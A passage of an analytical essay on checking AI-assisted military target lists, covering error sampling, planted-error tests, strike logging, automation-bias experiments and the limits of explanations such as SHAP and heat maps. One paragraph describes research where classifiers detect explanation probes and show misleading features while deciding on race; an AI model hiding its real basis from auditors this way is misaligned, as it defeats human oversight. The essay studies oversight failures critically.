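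The Israeli military reportedly did something like this before it approved Lavender's lists. If the checkers could tell who was a lawful target, finding 10% wrong in a random sample of several hundred entries would have put the error rate at roughly 7% to 14%. The method was reasonable, but the officers described later changes to the threshold, and a single check in October is weak evidence about a list made with a different threshold in November. A better procedure would repeat the check after every change to the data, features or threshold, and would sample extra entries from just above the cut-off.

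### Planting errors

Sampling measures the accuracy of the list but not how many wrong entries the reviewers catch. A force can measure that by adding entries it knows to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security services do this with software that inserts pictures of guns and knives into X-ray images of ordinary luggage.

If reviewers reject 20 of 50 planted entries, their detection rate is about 40%, with a plausible range of 27% to 55%. The commander can combine this rate with the error rate in a sample of the list to estimate the most important number, the share of approved entries that are wrong. For example, if 10% of the original entries are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those without rejecting any correct ones, about 6% of the approved entries are still wrong.

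The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches an obvious error, such as an entry for a nine-year-old, might still approve Anton. Past mistakes are the best source of test entries, so a force that doesn't investigate its mistakes will have trouble writing a good test. The force also needs a reliable way to stop a planted entry from reaching an aircrew. The safest way is to run the test on a copy of the system that has no connection to the one that issues orders, though reviewers may then guess that it is a test and take more care than usual.

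### Expiry dates

Neither method would necessarily have saved Anton. His entry failed because a line in a register was three years old, and a simple rule could have caught that. Each fact in the system would carry the date somebody last confirmed it and an expiry date, after which the software must treat it as unknown. When the link between Anton and the phone expired, the software would have stopped attributing 41 calls to him, and he would have dropped off the list until somebody checked.

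Facts go out of date at different speeds. A bridge will probably be in the same place next year, while a phone in a war zone may change hands in an afternoon. Frequent rechecking takes a lot of work. If 10,000 entries each need confirmation every 90 days, staff must recheck about 111 a day, and overworked staff might start renewing dates without checking the entries. The log should therefore record the evidence for each renewal.

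Although an expiry date can't detect a recent fact that was wrong from the start, it is easy to implement, doesn't depend on a tired person's attention, and guards against outdated facts that rereading the records would miss.

### Logs and the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

None of these methods works for long if the force doesn't record what its software did. The best documented example is the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the Iraqi student (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on one of its bases in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from where al-Rawi was standing, and his brother had to identify his remains.

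Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that AI had helped to find the targets. She told Bloomberg that month that the command had been using computer vision to identify possible threats. The Pentagon later sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence that did not describe how he died.

The command's spokesperson first told reporters that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. These answers are hard to reconcile, unless "no indication" means only that nobody had written anything down. Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

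So the public cannot tell what went wrong, and perhaps the military can't either. If software wrongly marked the car and an analyst agreed, the remedy would be to retrain the model. If the car was a lawful target but nobody saw the man beside it or expected anyone to be there, the remedy would be to watch the street for longer. If AI had no part in the strike, the software could be left alone. Dorsey told The Independent that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

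A useful log would record which version of the software proposed the entry, the threshold in use that day, and the data the software used, with their dates. It would also record what appeared on the reviewer's screen, which records the reviewer opened, how long the review took and who made the decision. An investigator could then rerun the same software on the same data and see whether it proposed the same entry. A force could also compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't, which Shabibi could not do for Somalia.

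The US military has taken a small step in this direction. The Independent reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, used AI so routinely by 2025 that it created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure helps only if it stays attached when an analyst copies the finding into a target folder. Otherwise, the commander can't tell from the folder that AI generated the finding.

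In September 2026, Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, testified at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing about statistical inference, the ways AI systems fail and how to audit them afterwards (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Investigators can't question a statistical model as they would an analyst, so they have to reconstruct its output from stored inputs, which they can't do if nobody stored them.

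Congress could demand such records. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Al-Rawi's case suggests that legislators could name a strike and ask for a list of the software that contributed to it, since an answer within a day would show that the logs work.

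### Writing the tests into law

Several Senate bills would require checks before a system is used. Just Security's comparison of them finds broad agreement that testing is essential, but little guidance on what a successful test should show. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act is unusually specific. It would require AI systems involved in the use of force to have error rates no higher than those of trained human operators.

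That rule seems like a sensible minimum, but it has two gaps. Applying it requires measuring how often trained humans are wrong, and militaries publish almost nothing about that. It also limits the rate of errors but not their number. If 10% of proposed targets are wrong, a staff that proposes 100 a day makes 10 errors, while software that proposes 1,000 a day makes 100 and still complies with the rule.

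Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in operational environments with a realistic number of civilians present. The number matters because a system that flags 2% of civilians will flag only one on a test range with 50 of them and look excellent, but will flag 20,000 in a city of a million. Terrain and weather also affect accuracy. Snow cut the accuracy of an early version of Maven to 30%, according to Just Security, and US officials have said that it can fall below 30% in deserts like that of western Iraq, where al-Rawi died.

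Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a human for additional review. It would probably miss entries like Anton's, which don't look anomalous.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change". If the extended directive kept its existing rules on testing and auditing, those rules would be more likely to cover a program that only compiles a list for humans to read.

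### Objections to relying on early checks

All of these measurements depend on finding out who the people on the list were, and often nobody does. A strike may destroy the evidence, the enemy may control the area, and a dead man's family may not want to talk to the army that killed him. Suppose analysts examine 100 entries and establish that 70 are lawful targets and 10 are not, but can't decide about the other 20. The error share in the sample is then between 10% and 30%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the 20 would give 12.5%, but that is only right if the undecided cases resemble the rest. The error share among them may well be higher, since a civilian with no connection to an armed group leaves little evidence either way.

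A force can reduce this problem by investigating the sample before it attacks anyone, while the people in it are alive and investigators can still observe them. It can't easily investigate afterwards if it has cut the staff who examine civilian harm, as Just Security says the Trump administration has.

Test results also go out of date because people change their behaviour. Wolf notes that many members of armed groups try not to show any reliable sign of membership. Once fighters learn that changing phones attracts attention, they may stop doing it. If a list contains 900 members and 100 civilians, its error share is 10%. If half of the members then give up the habits that put them on the list, 450 members and 100 civilians remain. The error share is now 18%, although the software is unchanged and last month's test result was 10%. Civilians' behaviour changes as well, usually not by choice,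 as when shelling drives a district's residents from their homes.

Repeated sampling can detect this, but if each sample takes two weeks and the fighters adapt in one, the commander's estimate will always be for an outdated list. This problem is probably smaller for buildings and heavy equipment than for people, although armies camouflage those too.

No amount of testing can remove the objection that a good average does not verify the person the force is about to attack. If samples show that only 1% of a list is wrong, Anton could still be on that list without making the figure false. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures don't necessarily make them inadequate. That is a fair way to judge a commander's system as a whole, but it doesn't establish that the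 next man is a fighter.

Supporters of early checks can reply that all evidence is uncertain, and that a commander who relies on an informant also accepts some risk of error. But an informant who knows the family would give a different answer depending on whether Anton or Marek had the phone, while the 1% error rate would be the same either way. On a list of 37,000, the commander can expect about 370 wrong entries, but the rate doesn't help find them.

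## How often people catch a wrong recommendation

Supporters of human review expect reviewers to catch a useful share of the wrong entries, and critics expect them to catch very few. Knowing the actual share would settle much of this argument, but militaries haven't published it, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers know which recommendations are wrong.

Results vary widely between experiments. In one, a machine gave random answers, and people changed their own answers in well over half of the cases where it disagreed with them. In another, West Point cadets who received wrong advice from an algorithm switched to it about 8% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from how well participants could see the right answer for themselves.

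### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated a series of drone attacks. In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of drone strike damage.

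The robot agreed with participants in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether they were right. Among 135 students in a laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were correct. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In a second experiment with 423 people online, 65.0% of first answers were correct. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

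When the robot agreed with participants, they almost never changed their answers, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was worthless. A reviewer already inclined to approve Anton's entry might likewise feel surer after seeing the score of 87.

The robot didn't have to be lifelike to change people's answers. In the online experiment, participants reversed 65.1% of the answers disputed by a version that stopped talking once the mission began and displayed its answers in a text box, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid version. They were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests that people may resist wrong advice to attack more than wrong advice to hold fire.

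The participants had some reason to defer to the robot, although Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is usually sensible to change an uncertain answer when a more capable partner disagrees. The participants could not learn that the robot's advice was useless, because nobody told them which answers had been right and they could not look at the photographs again. Those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had been more confident at the start (66%) than those who changed them (49%).

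The experiment therefore measures how people behave when they have nothing to check the advice against. This makes it a fair comparison with B., the Israeli officer who reportedly approved entries without looking at the raw intelligence, but a poor one with an analyst who can replay the drone video. The researchers say the task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

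*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) describes a larger experiment that gave people something they could check. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features the researchers had partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification and the person could switch to it. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and made its advice right or wrong at random.

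People who knew least about AI changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little more knowledge and experience of AI, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

These percentages don't show how many errors people caught. The advice was often right, so someone who switched may have been correcting their own mistake. Participants also found the task very hard. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

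Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to measuring a detection rate. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Their main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could compare the aircraft with a guide and see that the advice was wrong. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimate that the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

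The cadets caught fewer than 92% of the errors, because some had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and had no reason to switch. They got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they started with the right answer in 77% of the cases where the advice was wrong and gave it up in about 8%, so they caught roughly 69% of the errors. The same calculation gives about 34% for the civilians, who got 52% of the practice rounds right.

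Both estimates are rough and probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features. But they suggest the cadets' advantage came more from identifying aircraft better (25 percentage points) than from resisting bad advice (10 points). If that also holds for targeting, a force would gain more by teaching analysts to read call records than by warning them about automation bias.

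The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. Kahn and colleagues count this as a sign of good calibration, and in ordinary work it would be. But officers who rely on a system's test record will do badly if the developer exaggerates it.

The comparison also can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians and knew more about AI. They were also 72% men, compared with 43% of the civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

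### Distrust without detection

Two recent studies with military participants found no sign of automation bias. The larger is *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) adds that more detailed information removed this difference. He criticises legal scholars for assuming, without testing it, that operators defer to AI, but also calls his own experiment a single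 study with clear limitations.

The result counts against critics' expectation that soldiers will accept whatever a program proposes. But a lower approval rate doesn't show how well people can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, because they may be rejecting more of both. People may also be more careful in a study than after months of working with software that has nearly always seemed right.

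In the other experiment, conducted in Australia, 81 trainee officers watched video clips through the sight of a remote-controlled gun (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). In each clip a stranger approached a friendly soldier, and the participant had about 20 seconds to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often participants chose correctly.

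This is reassuring about wrong labels, but it also means that correct labels gave participants little of the help they needed. In one set of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, participants watching the sharper video chose correctly about 93% of the time when he had a rifle, but only about 29% when he had a camera. That would mean most of them shot a man with a camera, and the correct labels seem to have done little to prevent it.

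The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits its conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. The researchers had warned all participants that labels could be wrong, and they suspect that some then ignored every label. With only 81 participants, they could also have missed a moderate effect.

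People's statements about whether they trust a machine are even weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Holbrook's participants might also have said they didn't follow their robot blindly, since it had told them it was fallible, but they followed it anyway.

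### Rejecting correct advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. It can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

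Horowitz and Kahn describe crews relying too much on automation in two accidents in 2003, in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The system's automated identification made mistakes, and the crews' established practice was to accept its settings. A general warning to distrust the software might have helped them, but the crew of the *Vincennes* needed to trust theirs more.

It is hard to say how common this aversion is. Kahn and colleagues report a rate of about 44% for the cadets and 45% for the civilians, and conclude that people discount correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. However, these are percentages of all the easier rounds with an algorithm, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. If the 44% counted only rejections, the cadets would have rejected almost 90% of the correct advice they received. More likely, it includes participants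 who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, in which case it mostly counts agreement with the algorithm.

Unnecessary rejections take time and let some real targets escape, but a wrong approval can kill people, which can't be undone. A commander might therefore reasonably prefer reviewers who reject too much. Such reviewers help only if they reject wrong entries more often than correct ones, and neither the Israeli nor the Australian experiment found this.

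### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that people make with automation. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, as when a reviewer approves Anton. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a reviewer doesn't notice the clinic in the photograph because the no-strike list produced no alert. The aircraft experiments measured only errors of commission.

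*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how often people catch an automated aid's mistakes. Students in a simple flight simulation watched a set of gauges while doing another task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and all of them knew that the gauges were always right. The students with the aid largely stopped looking at the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, they missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid told them to do something that the gauges contradicted, they did it in about 65% of cases.

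People are more likely to miss a machine's errors when it performs steadily. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulator while automation monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between higher and lower. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues quote, also found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

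People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even without a machine's advice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and are less inclined to report a doubtful shape.

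Third, developers tend to fix obvious mistakes first, such as entries for children or dead people, because users complain about them. As the software improves, a larger share of its remaining errors will look like Anton's entry.

A more accurate system can leave fewer errors on the list even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose software proposes 1,000 entries, 10% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. That leaves 40 wrong entries. In an improved version, only 1% of entries are wrong, but because errors are now so rare, reviewers catch only 30% of them. Seven wrong entries remain, and the drop is almost entirely due to the better software. But if the force uses the improved version to propose 10,000 entries, 100 will be wrong, reviewers will catch 30, and 70 will remain. These detection rates are invented, but they show why a commander shouldn't assume that a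 rate measured on last year's less accurate software still applies.

The military experiments avoided this problem by giving participants wrong advice about half the time, because rarer errors would have produced too little data. Reviewers who see one wrong entry in ten, or one in a hundred, will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than the participants did.

### Time, workload and experience

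The aircraft experiments don't isolate the effect of time pressure, the most common explanation for poor review. In the harder rounds, the researchers gave participants 7 seconds instead of 10 and also hid more of the aircraft. Participants switched their answers after an algorithm's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds, which could be due to either change. Horowitz and Kahn tested no hypothesis about time limits because they regard the effect of such limits as well established by research in other fields.

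Reviewers' actual time limits are also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues cite a Washington Post investigation and think the first reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge Lavender's proposals were likely wrong. They think Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

Workload has a clearer effect. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers who only monitored the engines caught nearly all of the automation's failures, but they became complacent when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A reviewer who is answering messages and watching a second screen is in much the same position, even if the schedule allows ten minutes per entry.

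Experienced people catch more wrong recommendations, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced, a group of only five, about 46% of the time, even though they had the X-ray in front of them.

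This experience was in reading X-rays, which is different from knowledge of AI. In the nine-country survey, people who knew a little about AI switched their answers more often than people who knew nothing about it. If the pattern Horowitz and Kahn found also applies to soldiers, an officer who has taken a short course on AI may need more supervision than one who has taken none.

### Training and accountability

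Warnings have had inconsistent results. Holbrook's robot introduced itself by saying it could be wrong, and most participants still deferred to it. The Australian trainees heard that the labels could be wrong and apparently disregarded the labels. The most likely explanation is that the trainees could see the man and what he was carrying, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people specifically about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. They also found that crews of two made just as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, which weakens the argument that several reviewers will catch what one misses.

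Accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment, telling professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance didn't help, but pilots who already felt responsible for their use of the automation checked it more. Students may react more strongly than pilots to a researcher's instruction because pilots are used to being accountable for their work.

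None of these experiments suggests that having to sign the form would make reviewers more careful when their superiors, like B.'s, want more targets.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One proposed remedy is to make reviewers examine the evidence and form their own opinion before they see the software's recommendation, so that they have something to compare it with.

All of the participants in the experiments by Holbrook and by Horowitz and Kahn committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order helped. Holbrook's participants still abandoned most of the answers the robot disputed, which shows that answering first isn't enough when people are unsure.

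In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI tool that showed its findings either at the start or after the radiologist had recorded a provisional opinion. Those who recorded an opinion first agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

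The provisional opinion did not lengthen the work, which surprised the researchers, but radiologists have to look at the X-ray anyway. A reviewer who would otherwise glance at a name and a score would have to read the evidence, which could take far longer. Reading the call records and forming an opinion on 1,000 entries would take 167 hours at ten minutes each, compared with less than six hours at 20 seconds each.

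Hiding Anton's score doesn't hide the fact that the software proposed him, because it proposed everyone in the queue. For a blind judgment, the force would have to mix in people the software had not flagged. Adding one such person for every entry would raise the review time from 167 hours to 333. That is too much for a whole list during a war, but it may be feasible for a sample or for the entries closest to the threshold.

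Holbrook and colleagues suggest other ways to make people think before they accept advice, such as requiring a pause or showing the recommendation only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced overreliance on AI among people planning healthy meals. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a military force that introduced them should expect complaints and workarounds.

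### From volunteers and radiologists to target lists

Reviewers in real targeting have some advantages that suggest they would do better than the volunteers in the experiments. They are trained, they can often ask a colleague, and they may have days to review a planned target. The cadets had not yet served as officers, but their results show that skill at the task can matter a great deal.

Other differences suggest that real reviewers may catch fewer wrong recommendations than the cadets did. The aircraft test took the cadets about 12 minutes, which is too short for boredom or trust to build up. B. and the American artillery targeter both became careless only after they had come to trust the software. Participants in an experiment lose nothing by disagreeing with the machine, whereas a reviewer may have to explain a rejection to an impatient superior. Kahn and colleagues note that personnel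 could also be told, under standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, but their experiment did not test this.

Radiologists are in some respects a better comparison for target reviewers than students are, because they are skilled professionals making serious decisions. They can also learn from their mistakes, because a biopsy or a later scan often reveals what a shadow on the original scan was. If the Israeli military did stop assessing strikes on suspected junior militants, as +972 Magazine's sources said, its reviewers had no similar way to find out whether they had been right.

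The most important difference is probably whether the reviewer can see the mistake in the material. In the aircraft test, the Australian clips and the X-ray studies, a careful person could often find the mistake by looking at the picture. These experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how often reviewers would notice that a box labelled "missile launcher" surrounds a water tanker. Anton's records contain no visible mistake, so a reviewer with the cadets' estimated detection rate of 69% could still approve his entry every time.

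## Whether an explanation lets the reviewer check the reasoning

Anton's reviewer couldn't see how three facts about a phone became a score of 87. Directive 3000.09 already requires the weapon systems it covers to use technologies that the relevant personnel can explain. But experiments give little evidence that software that explains itself would let a reviewer do a reasoning check in a few minutes, when it would otherwise take a data scientist weeks. Explanations do sometimes help people catch wrong answers, but mostly by pointing to something they can check for themselves, so the reviewer finishes a source check faster but still hasn't checked the reasoning.

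In this section, an explanation is whatever the software displays about why it produced a particular output. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the output. An explanation can be faithful without being useful to a reviewer, or useful without being faithful.

### A list of influential features

Anton's screen showed the simplest kind of explanation, a list of the features that raised his score. Some programs also put a number beside each feature. If the score is a weighted sum, these numbers are exact, because each feature contributes its value times its weight.

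Many classifiers are more complicated than that, so engineers estimate the contributions afterwards. A popular method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It starts from a typical person's score, switches in the real person's features one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. With n features, the contribution of feature i is

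φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are set to the person's real values. The contributions add up to the difference between this person's score and the typical score.

Suppose a typical resident scores 12, someone with either suspicious calls or a suspicious chat group scores 60, and someone with both scores 62. For the person with both, the calls add 48 points if counted first and 2 if counted second, which averages 25. The chat group also gets 25. Either one alone would have produced almost the whole score, but a reviewer who reads "calls +25, chat group +25" will probably think that each supplies half of the case.

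The list also doesn't show that both features come from Marek's handset, or how many civilians share them. It shows how much each fact moved the score, but not whether the fact is true or is good evidence of anything.

Even an explanation's account of which features a model used can be wrong. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that made decisions based on race but produced explanations that pointed to harmless features. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial inputs, and the classifiers detected those inputs and applied a harmless rule to them. A contractor would seldom have a reason to do this deliberately, but a force that buys software can't treat the features listed in an explanation as proof of what the software uses.

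### A highlighted region of an image

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the label. One way to make it is to cover a small patch, run the detector again, note how far the confidence falls, and repeat across the whole picture. Faster methods, such as Grad-CAM, calculate a similar map from values inside the network.

If a detector labels a truck "missile launcher" and a heat map highlights a long tube on its back, the reviewer learns where to look. The map doesn't show which features of the tube mattered, or why the detector didn't output "crane" or "water tank" instead. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) shows two heat maps for one photograph of a husky. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look nearly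 the same.

Some maps depend even less on the detector. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, so that it could no longer recognise anything. Several methods still produced much the same map, because they mostly traced edges in the picture. Grad-CAM passed this test because its maps changed when the weights were randomised.

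A heat map is most useful when it highlights something clearly irrelevant. Fok and Weld mention a lung cancer classifier that highlights an artefact outside the lung. A launcher detector might similarly highlight the timestamp on an image. They give two reasons why this seldom helps with a single decision. First, most mistakes have a plausible cause, such as the long cylinder on the back of a tanker, so the highlighted area doesn't reveal the mistake. Second, a detector can be right for a bad reason, so a reviewer who sees the timestamp highlighted still has to work out whether the truck is a launcher, and has saved no time.

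A plain box around the truck may help the reviewer more than the heat map does. The box doesn't show why the system identified the object as a truck, but anyone can look at the image inside it and check whether a truck is there.

### A written justification

A language model writes a justification one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it, including the instructions, the records supplied, any analyst's notes and what the model has already written. A justification written before the recommendation can therefore affect it, while one written afterwards gives reasons for an answer the model has already written. Developers can also connect the model to a search tool so that its justification can include links to records.

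A paragraph like this gives reasons that the reviewer can dispute, which a heat map does not. But it may leave out records that the search missed and parts of the input that influenced the recommendation. The length of an explanation doesn't indicate its quality either. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the answers were no more accurate.

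### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld wanted to understand why explanations sometimes improved people's decisions in experiments but more often did nothing or made them worse. They argue that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that how faithfully it reflects the AI's reasoning matters much less.

Their main example is a maze. If the software reports only that a path to the exit exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can follow it with a finger in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has similar problems, which are very slow to solve but whose solutions are quick to check.

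The time an explanation saves depends on how long it takes to check and how often the recommendations are right. Suppose judging an entry from scratch takes s minutes, checking its explanation takes v minutes, and a fraction a of the recommendations are right. If the check always exposes a wrong recommendation, and the reviewer then starts from scratch, the average time per entry is v + (1 − a)s. With s at 60, v at 5 and a at 0.9, that is 11 minutes, so a list of 1,000 entries takes about 183 hours instead of 1,000. If checking takes 55 minutes, the average is 61 minutes, so it would be faster to ignore the explanation.

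The paper sorts 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In all five where it did, the person and the software together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld built the theory to fit existing results and decided themselves which explanations counted as verifiable. The five successes also come from mazes and question answering, where the evidence fits on a screen. The theory is plausible even without the table, but nobody has tested it on target folders.

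Many checks on a target list can show that the evidence for an entry is faulty, but not that the entry itself is wrong. If the system cites a photograph as evidence of a launcher and the reviewer sees no launcher in it, the building may still contain one. The reviewer should refuse to approve the entry, but can't report that the building is harmless.

Rankings are even harder to check. Suppose the maze has three exits and the software identifies one as the nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the path to that exit won't help a person verify the answer, because they have nothing to compare it with, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. By the same logic, a reviewer can't check a paragraph on why a warehouse belongs at the top of the list without similar material on the entries below it.

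### Two justifications for one building

Suppose a decision support system lists a two-storey building on the edge of a town as a command post. The justification could read, "Two vehicles with raised antenna masts were in the courtyard on 3 May", with a link to the image, or it could read, "The pattern of activity at the building is consistent with a command post."

Within a minute, the reviewer can open the image in the first version. It may show the building next door or date from 3 May of the previous year, or the vehicles may belong to a television station. Any of these findings would stop the entry, and the reviewer can make them without knowing how the software works.

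If the system supports a target with a clear image of vehicles at a building, the reviewer can verify that the vehicles were there on that day. The image doesn't establish that the building is a command post now, though a reviewer can easily make that inference without noticing. The software may also have picked that image out of forty, where the other 39 show signs of civilian life such as children and laundry. A force could guard against this by requiring the most recent image to be shown beside the most incriminating one. Even a clear image isn't independent confirmation, because the system already used it.

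The reviewer can't check the second justification as written. To do so, they would have to repeat the original analysis by finding out what the activity was, when it took place and who recorded it, then comparing it with activity at ordinary buildings.

The phrase "consistent with" also gives the reviewer very little information. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 large buildings in a district are command posts, and that 90% of the command posts and 45% of the other buildings show a given pattern, such as people coming and going at odd hours. Then 18 command posts show the pattern, and so do 441 other buildings, such as clinics, bakeries, town halls and blocks of flats. All 459 could correctly be described as "consistent with" a command post, but only about 4% of them are command posts.

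The vague sentence may well be the more faithful of the two. Perhaps the software relied on the pattern of activity, and a language model found the photograph afterwards to support the conclusion. That would be a serious defect for someone auditing the software, because citing the photograph would obscure how the system works, but the person reviewing this one entry is still better off with the photograph.

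### What happened when people got explanations

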